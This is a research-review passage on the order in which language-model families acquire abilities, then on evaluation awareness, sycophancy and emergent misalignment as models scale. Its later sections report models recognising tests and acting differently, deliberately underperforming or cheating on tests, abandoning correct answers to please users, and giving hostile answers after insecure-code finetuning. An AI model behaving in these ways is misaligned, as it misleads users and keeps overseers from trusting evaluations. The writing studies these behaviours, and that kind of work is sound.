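The models range from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and come from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360, an open-model project. Of LLM360's two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on text weighted towards code. Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, while Liu and colleagues followed the other models over a trillion.

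### How well the orders agree

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by onset in each model, using a pass mark of 80%, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of models. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that the last two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

Correlations between the orders in which two models acquire tasks range from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs. At 0.81, two models agree on which of two tasks comes first roughly four times in five. Copying appears first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge come later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. Liu and colleagues list nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and their results include a 2.8-billion-parameter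 Pythia model missing from the list.

Similar size seems to matter more than a shared developer:

| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 |
| OLMo 2 7B and Crystal 7B | 0.92 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M | 0.64 |

The smallest OLMo 2 model agrees better with a Pythia model of about the same size than with the largest OLMo 2 model. So differences between families don't stand out, at least among these open models, all fairly small by current standards.

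Some tasks have too few questions to reliably date when a model learns them. The three logic tasks each have 12 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right at any one checkpoint, so it may well pass by luck at some point in training. To check for this, Liu and colleagues required three passes in a row, and the mean correlation was still 0.79.

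### Tasks that no model learns

A more serious problem is that all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place in its order. If two models fail the same tasks, these ties alone make their orders look alike. For example, if both models learn the same 60 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders and never learn the other 30, their rank correlation is still 0.69. If they never learn 12 of the 90 tasks instead of 30, it is 0.35.

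At least some of the 91 tasks are like this. In a later analysis, Liu and colleagues discarded composite tasks whose scores barely changed during training, which left 26 of the 38. They say that the discarded tasks involved reversal, as in "olleh", and that models usually scored zero on them throughout training. Shared failures could also explain why models of similar size agree best, since they are likely to fail the same tasks.

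Shared failures probably don't explain all the agreement. With a pass mark of 50%, models should fail fewer tasks, yet the mean correlation rises to 0.86. Repeating the calculation only on tasks that both models eventually pass would show how much agreement remains.

### Do composite tasks come after their parts?

If a model builds complex skills from simple ones, it should learn to write "running" and to capitalise words before it can write "RUNNING". Liu and colleagues report 76 comparisons of a composite task with its parts. Models learned the composite no earlier than either part in 54 cases, before only one part in 19, and before both in 3. It's unclear why there are only 76 comparisons, because testing 38 composite tasks in every model would give more than 300.

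If a composite task and its two parts were learned in random order, each of the three outcomes would occur in about 25 cases, so the result is far from random. But "no earlier" includes ties, and a composite that the model never learns can't come before its parts, so the reversal tasks count in favour of the hypothesis without testing it.

All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter, possibly because of how Liu and colleagues tested this skill. Their example for the simple task is a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree", answer "t"), while the composites use single words, as in turning "AFGHANISTAN" into "a". The model may have been able to find the first letter of a word well before that of a sentence. Some composites also have a shortcut, because a word and its translation often start with the same letter, as "hello" and "hola" do.

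### Why agreement falls under relative thresholds

Liu and colleagues compared four definitions of onset on 36 pairs from nine models. When they defined onset relative to each model's own best score, much of the agreement in order disappeared.

| Definition of onset | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Score above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
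| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.5, two models agree on which of two tasks comes first only about two times in three.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in model strength, since relative thresholds are lower for weak models. If that fully explained it, models of similar strength should agree about equally well under both kinds of threshold. Their results for individual pairs of models allow a rough test if size is used as a proxy for strength. The table gives average correlations at the 50% level.

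| Pairs | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 pairs | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The six pairs of 7-billion-parameter models | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| The three pairs within Pythia | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 2 13B with each of the three Pythia models | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Differences in strength explain only part of the fall in agreement. The last row fits their explanation, because it pairs the largest OLMo 2 with models from an older and weaker family. But the 7-billion-parameter models differ much less in strength, and their agreement still falls by 0.31, nearly as much as the average for all pairs. The Pythia models differ up to 29-fold in size, yet their agreement hardly falls (it falls more at the 80% level, from 0.77 to 0.59).

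Another part may be that an absolute threshold mixes the timing of learning with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model learns two tasks at the same pace, but its score levels off at 100% on one and 82% on the other. It passes 80% on the first task when it has completed four fifths of its learning, and on the second when it has almost finished. The first ability therefore seems to emerge earlier. With a relative threshold, both have the same onset.

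Relative thresholds also order the tasks that tied for last place almost at random. If a model's best score on a 20-question task is one right answer, a single lucky guess determines the onset. So the true agreement in timing is probably higher than 0.5, but 0.81 includes a good deal of agreement on which tasks are hard. The results are stronger evidence that the same tasks are hard for different families than that the families learn them on the same schedule.

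### Could similar training text explain the agreement?

All these models were trained on large collections of mostly English text, much of it from the web. In any such collection, "the capital of France is Paris" appears far more often than a French word spelled backwards. If models learn common patterns first, as Huang and colleagues' experiments with planted examples suggest, different families could acquire abilities in the same order simply because the same patterns are common in their training text.

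Crystal's training text contains more code, so it offers a partial test of whether training text affects the order. The order in which Crystal acquires abilities correlates at 0.87 with Amber's and at 0.92 with those of both OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, so the extra code had no obvious effect. But most of the tasks involve everyday words, which can still appear billions of times in training text that contains a lot of code. A stronger test would change how often examples of particular tasks appear and check whether the order changes.

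Other experiments show that training text can affect how well a model learns these tasks, and whether it learns some things at all. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares four models trained on over 100 billion tokens of natural language. Three of them were first trained on formal material. On 17 tasks from the suite by Liu and colleagues, the model that started with logical derivations averaged 87.4% at the end of training, against 77.3% for the model trained only on natural language. The models that started with the other two kinds of formal material averaged 80.3% and 76.8%, so the benefit depended on the material.

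*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* describes a more direct manipulation, which varied the share of training passages containing a repeated pair of tokens. When the share was only 30%, no induction heads (the attention heads that continue earlier patterns) formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not clearly change when they formed.

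The onset depended on two settings that developers choose, the number of passages per training step (batch size) and the length of those passages. Model size made no significant difference. In the fitted formula, the number of tokens needed is proportional to batch size to the power 0.63, so the onset takes about 55% more tokens when the batch size doubles. Two families with the same architecture and training text could therefore develop the same mechanism at different points in training, which is a good reason to compare the order in which families acquire abilities rather than when they acquire them.

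### The same phases in three architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether the architecture matters. They trained 18 small models using three architectures, the transformer (which nearly all the models discussed so far use), Mamba and RWKV. They trained each architecture with six random seeds, and models with the same seed received the same text in the same order. They also tested existing Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-2.

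Their behavioural probe was the probability a model gives to the next word in ordinary sentences, none of which appeared in the training text by design. They compared this probability with predictions from simple word counts. After "once upon a", for example, overall word frequency favours a word like "the", while counts of four-word sequences favour "time".

Every model went through the same phases. At first its predictions mostly followed overall word frequency. Then frequency mattered less and longer sequences mattered more, until the balance settled. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, and for at least half at all but the earliest checkpoints.

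The timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but for GPT-2 the larger model was later.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause. This is plausible for the move from single words to longer sequences, because a model needs much less text to learn how common "time" is than to learn what follows "once upon a". But that is weak evidence that the task also explains the order in which models learn plurals, capitals and arithmetic, which these experiments didn't test.

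Similar training text could also explain the similarities between families. Each model was trained on either OpenWebText or the Pile. When Michaelov and colleagues predicted a model's behaviour using word counts from the collection it had not trained on, the results barely changed. This suggests that their method is robust, but it also shows that the two collections are similar in the respects that mattered here. In addition, they tested Mamba and RWKV models only at 130 to 169 million parameters, with about 2 billion training tokens.

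### Does a behavioural jump match a change inside the model?

If families share an order of behavioural onsets, they may also share an order of internal changes. Liu and colleagues looked for a connection between behaviour and internal changes using function vectors, which are averages of a model's activations while it performs a task correctly. They predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

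The squared correlation makes these predictions look better than they are, because it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. For OLMo 2 13B, predicting from simple tasks alone gave a slightly higher squared correlation than predicting from all tasks (0.86 against 0.84), but the average error more than doubled, from 10 to 24 percentage points. The method also needs examples that the model already answers correctly, so it can't predict an ability that has yet to appear.

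*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Kennesaw State University, addresses the question across eight open families. It uses 65 tasks per family to look for behavioural jumps, then trains linear probes on every layer for 27 MMLU subjects, giving 216 combinations of family and subject. Where accuracy jumped sharply, the information that the probes could extract tended to change at the same point. This information became available in earlier layers, while the layers where it was strongest moved deeper into the network. The connection was a matter of degree and varied between families.

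The thesis covers 37 checkpoints, fewer than five per family. Five checkpoints give only four intervals, so the largest behavioural change and the largest internal change would fall in the same interval a quarter of the time by chance. MMLU is also an awkward choice because, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, much of a jump in scores can come from learning to answer with a letter. An internal change at the same point might reflect the answer format rather than knowledge of the subject.

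Checkpoints from a single training run can show more precisely when each change happened. In the induction head experiments, a model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence rose shortly after the heads formed. But the correct token's average rank improved as the heads formed, so part of the delay came from the scoring rule, which gives no credit until the correct token ranks first.

### Information that a model can't yet express

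*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why behaviour can lag behind internal change. A model's last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The readout is a table with one row of numbers for each token. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the corresponding number in that token's row and adds the results. Training adjusts the readout along with the rest of the model.

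For example, suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), the row for "is" is (1, 0) and the row for "are" is (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the model predicts "is". If training changes the row for "are" to (1, 1), its score becomes 3 and the model predicts "are", although the hidden state is the same. A behavioural probe would record a new ability at this point, even if the hidden state had encoded the difference between singular and plural for some time.

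He and colleagues tested this on sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They compared only the scores for "are" and "is", so guessing gives 50%. At training step 512 of 143,000, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia whether the subject was plural, but the model's own choices were still at chance. Replacing the model's readout with one from another intermediate checkpoint didn't improve those choices, so the hidden state probably had to change before the model could use the information.

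On ordinary text, however, the readout lagged behind the hidden states. When He and colleagues combined hidden states from step 256 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia with the readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.5 nats.

They then trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the model's outputs caught up sooner with what a linear probe could extract, yet the final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. The developer's choice of readout speed could therefore change when an early behaviour first appears, while hardly affecting the finished model. However, they ran each setting only once, and the readout made up 42% of these tiny models, compared with about 10% of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

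This delay is unlikely to have changed the order that Liu and colleagues found in Pythia, because they tested checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. The readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens into training. The delay matters more for research on the first few thousand steps, where many reported transitions occur.

### When an untrained model passes

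A linear probe can also succeed before the model has learned anything. He et al. used prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is "Jane". A linear probe picked the right person 92.8% of the time on a Pythia model at step 0, when its weights were still random. Random weights still pass some information about the words and their order to the hidden state, and the probe can learn to use it. Someone who tested only later checkpoints could easily take the probe's success as evidence that the model had learned to track who gave what to whom.

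The table compares linear probes of a slightly different kind with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's choices at the end of training. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Linear probe, untrained model | Linear probe, trained model | Trained model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73 | 100 | 75 |
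| Who receives the ring | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86 | 100 | 63 |
| Whether "x is greater than y" is true | 89 | 99 | 51 |

The results on the last task don't show that Pythia compares the numbers at all. After training, a linear probe is almost always right while the model does no better than guessing, but a linear probe already scored 89% before training. He and colleagues point out that the probe can learn a value for each number from the tokens themselves, since the same numbers appear in both its training and test examples. There is better evidence of a hidden ability for the verb after "The author that admires the senators", where the linear probe improved by 27 points during training and still scores 25 points higher than the model's own choices.

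## Do evaluation awareness, sycophancy and misalignment emerge with size?

Grammar and arithmetic questions have right answers, so researchers can check a model's choices and a linear probe's results against those answers. Dispositions, such as a tendency to agree with the user, have no such standard. Someone who asks for an opinion on a poem may want agreement, so researchers have to decide how much is too much. Developers also tune chat models towards some dispositions and away from others. If a larger model agrees with users less often, the cause may be different tuning rather than size.

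Small models are also hard to test because they may not understand a question well enough to show a disposition. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 did so 8% of the time. However, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24 to 32% of the time on an easier set of questions, so the result on the hard problems doesn't show that sycophancy emerges with capability. GPT-3.5 probably couldn't construct an argument leading to the wrong answer on those problems.

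Weak models can also look more sycophantic than they are. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models short moral accounts, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user reply. Even after a neutral remark, a checkpoint from the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage abandoned the planted verdict about 46% of the time, close to chance. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the rate at which models abandoned the verdict after neutral remarks from the rate after objections, and flagged checkpoints that failed questions with known answers. Without such controls, a curve for small models may reflect comprehension or noise instead of a disposition.

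### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can be scored against correct answers. It matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues claimed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) that this ability grows with model size, following a power law.

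They used linear probes on instruction-tuned models. To build a probe, they ran each model on 203 contrasting prompts based on questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" At every layer, they subtracted the average activations for deployment (ordinary use) from those for testing, which gave a direction that should point towards "this is a test". They then took 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from evaluations and some from deployment, and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along that direction.

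Chaudhary and colleagues scored the direction by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind gets a higher value than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. An AUROC near 0 also means good separation, but with the order reversed. For each model, they plotted the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer, and this distance rose with model size.

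The abstract describes 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but the paper names only ten outside Qwen: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The other five may be the Qwen2.5 models, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded from the main analysis because the models' signal appeared in unusual layers and other researchers had reported benchmark contamination.

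Excluding Qwen from the main analysis greatly affects the result. An appendix shows that the signal in Qwen does not rise with size, which contradicts the law. Of the remaining families, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. The smallest models are all Gemma and the largest is a Llama, so much of the pooled trend could come from differences between families.

The exclusion was also inconsistent. Chaudhary and colleagues dropped Qwen but kept Gemma, even though they suggested that the results in the two families might share a cause. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 departed from its family's pattern, with its strongest signal at layer 3, and they compared it with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose signal peaked at layer 2.

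The paper reports no exponent for its power law. The distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail. The paper also claims that the law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but a linear probe that separates two kinds of prompt doesn't show that a model will deceive anyone.

### Eleven models and no common trend

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same method to more sizes per family, including six of Qwen2.5. Manek also added a behavioural probe by asking each model to label the same 400 prompts "evaluation" or "deployment". Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the table, a depth near 0 means the linear probe worked best in the first layers, and a depth near 1 means it worked best in the last layers.

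| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7 |
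| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5 |

A power law fitted to the AUROCs' distances from 0.5 for the six Qwen models has an exponent of about −0.01, so there is essentially no trend. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error on each AUROC is roughly ±0.05, so the drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably real, but the difference between 14 and 32 billion could be noise. In Gemma 2, the signal clearly falls with size.

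The internal signal is also a poor predictor of what a model will answer. Qwen2.5 3B has the strongest signal in its family but labels prompts no better than chance. The smallest Llama has the strongest signal of all and also performs at chance, although only 60% of its answers were usable. On the behavioural probe alone, scores rise weakly with size in Qwen, where the three smaller models average 51% and the three larger ones 60%, and fall steeply in Gemma 2. A model that gives every prompt the same label also scores 50%, so the largest Gemma 2 may have a strong bias towards one word.

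Manek then checked whether Qwen had memorised the test. When given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the other families. The test questions were also harder for Qwen to predict than similar ones from another part of the dataset. These checks can't detect general exposure to writing about AI evaluations, but they weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

Manek's study isn't an exact replication. It uses the same contrasting prompts and 400 test prompts as the earlier study, but the only models in common are from the family that Chaudhary and colleagues excluded. It tests Gemma 2 instead of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 instead of Llama 3.1, and no models above 32 billion parameters. Manek also doesn't state whether the models were base or instruction-tuned.

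The scoring methods also differ. Manek took the highest AUROC at any layer, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues counted distance from 0.5 in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) gives layer-by-layer results that show this can matter. The highest AUROC for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 is 0.73, a distance of 0.23, but three of its layers score 0.22, a distance of 0.28. If the largest Gemma 2 also has a layer further below 0.5 than its highest-scoring layer is above it, its signal is stronger than Manek's table suggests.

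The same results include three sizes of Gemma 3, whose highest AUROC rises from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.75 at 4 billion and 0.79 at 12 billion. The signal seems to grow with size in Gemma 3 up to 12 billion parameters, shrink in Gemma 2 and show no trend in Qwen2.5. These results support Manek's conclusion that there is no universal law, though the earlier study may be right about some families.

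### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Most evaluation prompts look like exam questions, unlike most real requests, so a linear probe could separate the two by layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by rewriting real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

A linear probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of requests rewritten in an exam layout as evaluations. It also missed every test-dataset prompt written as casual conversation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect. When Devbunova trained another linear probe on requests and test-dataset prompts in both formats, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

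That improvement doesn't prove that the model represents being tested, because Devbunova checked the new linear probe on held-out prompts from the same collections it had trained on. The probe may have learned to recognise those collections. The result for ordinary training is more reliable, at least for this one model. It also suggests that where Manek's signal peaks in the first few layers, it could easily reflect layout, because those layers have processed very little of the prompt's meaning. Manek cautiously proposes a different explanation, that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier.

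Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to decide whether a prompt came from a test and explain why, then had a larger model classify the explanations. The table gives percentages of all explanations, including some that were left unclassified.

| Model | Layout or artificial-looking content | Apparent purpose or a remembered benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0 | 4.5 |
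| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 32.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium, 14B | 60.0 | 37.0 |

Within Gemma 3, explanations based on purpose or memory become common between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the change is sudden. The explanations may also not reflect how the model reached its answer, and larger models tend to write richer explanations of anything. Still, this pattern could explain why AUROC has no consistent relationship with size. If small models detect layout and larger ones combine layout with other cues, a single score mixes different skills.

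### What models say when tested

Researchers can study evaluation awareness in closed models only by asking the models questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. This is evidence that evaluation awareness grows across releases, but weaker evidence that it grows with size, because these companies don't disclose model sizes and newer models also have different training.

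The wording of the question affected the comparison. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a fixed set that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 12 models. A collection dominated by one developer's transcripts can also change the ranking, because all the models they compared rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

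Models rarely mention a test without being asked. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for signs that the models knew they were being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses had none. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

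They also compared training stages at two sizes of OLMo 3, the kind of crossed design needed to separate the effects of size and tuning. The figures are percentages of responses that show any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Instruction tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference tuning | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning version | 3.2 | 6.1 |

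Tuning has a much larger effect than size here, and size makes a clear difference only in the reasoning version. But GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all the positive cases weak or ambiguous. Explicit signs were most common in the base models, at 0.3 and 0.5% of responses, so the increase after tuning may partly reflect the way tuned models write.

Other tests give much higher figures. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. The rate varies so much between models and tests that a single figure for a family would be misleading.

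### The effect on other behavioural probes

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, every other behavioural probe measures a mixture of its disposition and its evaluation awareness. Suppose the small and large models in a family both break a rule on 20% of the tasks they take for real use and 2% of those they recognise as tests. The small model recognises 10% of the tests, so it breaks the rule on 18.2% of them. The large model recognises 80%, so it breaks the rule on 5.6%. The large model seems much better behaved, although both would break the rule equally often in deployment.

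Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more misaligned than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of skill, a model may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some apparent misalignment is itself sycophancy, because the model gives researchers the behaviour they seem to be looking for. If so, misconduct could rise with size because larger models are better at recognising what a test is about.

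Evaluation awareness already affects real safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Researchers comparing families can measure how easily each model recognises the test they are using, as Li and colleagues recommend. To find out whether a model acts on what it recognises, they also need versions of the same task that differ in how much they look like a test.

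### Sycophancy before and after tuning

Research on sycophancy and size began with Perez and colleagues (2022), who varied both model size and the number of preference-tuning steps. They gave models a user's first-person biography and checked whether their answers matched the user's views. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and preference tuning neither added nor removed this tendency.

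Later work on other model families gave conflicting results. Yao and colleagues recount that in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. In Google's PaLM, by contrast, base models with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic, and both larger size and instruction tuning made them more so.

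Yao and colleagues think the confusion comes partly from treating two behaviours as one. They tested 13 versions of open models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. These claims influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned version gave in more often than its base model.

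Huang and Cai found a less tidy pattern in 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories and ten families. In most of them, models already gave in to objections before any tuning. For OLMo 3 7B, a user's opposing opinion initially raised the chance of abandoning the planted verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps, this effect rose to 59 points. The rise is a clear sign of emergence over training steps, and its likely cause is the instruction-style data that the developer added to pretraining at that point. In the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, the tendency was present from the earliest checkpoint. In the Swiss model Apertus 8B, it stayed weak until instruction tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

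The two studies can have different results for base models because Yao and colleagues challenged factual answers that the model had given correctly, whereas Huang and Cai challenged moral verdicts that they had written themselves. A model may more easily give up a verdict that it didn't produce itself. Some base models were also trained on a good deal of instruction data, so "before tuning" doesn't mean the same thing in every family.

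Two model families with equal sycophancy scores may also give way to users on quite different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would give way on under pressure. Predictions based on its own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its behaviour without pressure. Predictions based on a model tuned from the same base in a different way removed only 19%.

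### Sycophancy and model size

The best evidence on size comes from *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026). The study tested 56 versions of models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on factual questions with one true and one false answer. It kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without pressure, then added a message endorsing the false answer.

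A model changes its answer when a message pushes it towards a false answer by more than its initial preference for the true one. De Marez and colleagues measured both the push and the preference in log-odds. For example, a model that gives the true answer a probability of 73% has a preference of 1, while one that gives it 95% has a preference of 3. If the same message pushes both by 2, the probabilities fall to 27% and 73%, so only the first model changes its answer. A larger model can therefore look less sycophantic just because it gave the true answer a higher probability before the message.

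In base models, the margin grew with size, and the push grew slightly. In tuned models, the margin grew faster and the push shrank. Tuning could make small models more sycophantic, but it usually made large ones less so. A study that tested only small or only large models could therefore misjudge how tuning affects sycophancy.

How often the model changed its answer also depended on the message. An expert's endorsement of the false answer changed the model's answer 55% of the time on average, compared with 17% for a user who was very unsure. When the user only described their job or background, without endorsing an answer, the rate stayed below 1%.

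Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar trend in 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Larger models less often abandoned a correct answer for a user's wrong one, though every model lost accuracy when the user was wrong. But they were no better than smaller models at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer. Accuracy fell most when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared opinion, as in "We think the answer is X", which cut the average by 29 percentage points to 28%. Qwen models were the most easily swayed overall.

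Larger tuned models usually resist false claims better, but size doesn't determine how sycophantic a model is. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much models' answers vary with social cues in the prompt. The answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama varied least, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely in how much theirs varied. None of these results shows a size at which sycophancy suddenly appears or disappears across families.

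### Emergent misalignment

In "emergent misalignment", "emergent" means that training on a narrow task unexpectedly leads to broad misbehaviour. Whether the effect grows with model size is a separate question. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to write code with security flaws, then asked them about unrelated matters, and some of the models gave harmful or hostile answers. Turner and colleagues (2025) followed this up in several sizes of Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

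*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finetuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared the alignment scores of each model's two versions. It repeated nearly every comparison with a second random seed. A positive number in the table means that the version trained on insecure code was more misaligned.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed | Significant difference |
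|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | Neither |
| Qwen3 Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second seed |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | Neither |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.07 | Not run | No |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second seed |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | Second seed, reversed |
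| GPT-OSS | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |

Only two models showed the effect consistently, both with over 200 billion parameters, and no model with 20 billion or fewer showed a significant effect. The effect seems to emerge with size across the full set of models, but this pattern is weak within families. GPT-OSS showed no significant effect even at 120 billion parameters, and two Llama models gave different results despite both having 70 billion parameters. With 23 comparisons, about one should reach significance by chance, which may explain the reversed result for Llama 3.3.

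The models compared also differ in ways other than size. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 are mixture-of-experts models, though so are the two GPT-OSS models. A large model may also learn more from the same finetuning data, so models trained equally may not have learned to write insecure code equally well. If Turner and colleagues' smaller models became misaligned with other training data, the apparent size threshold is specific to this training recipe.

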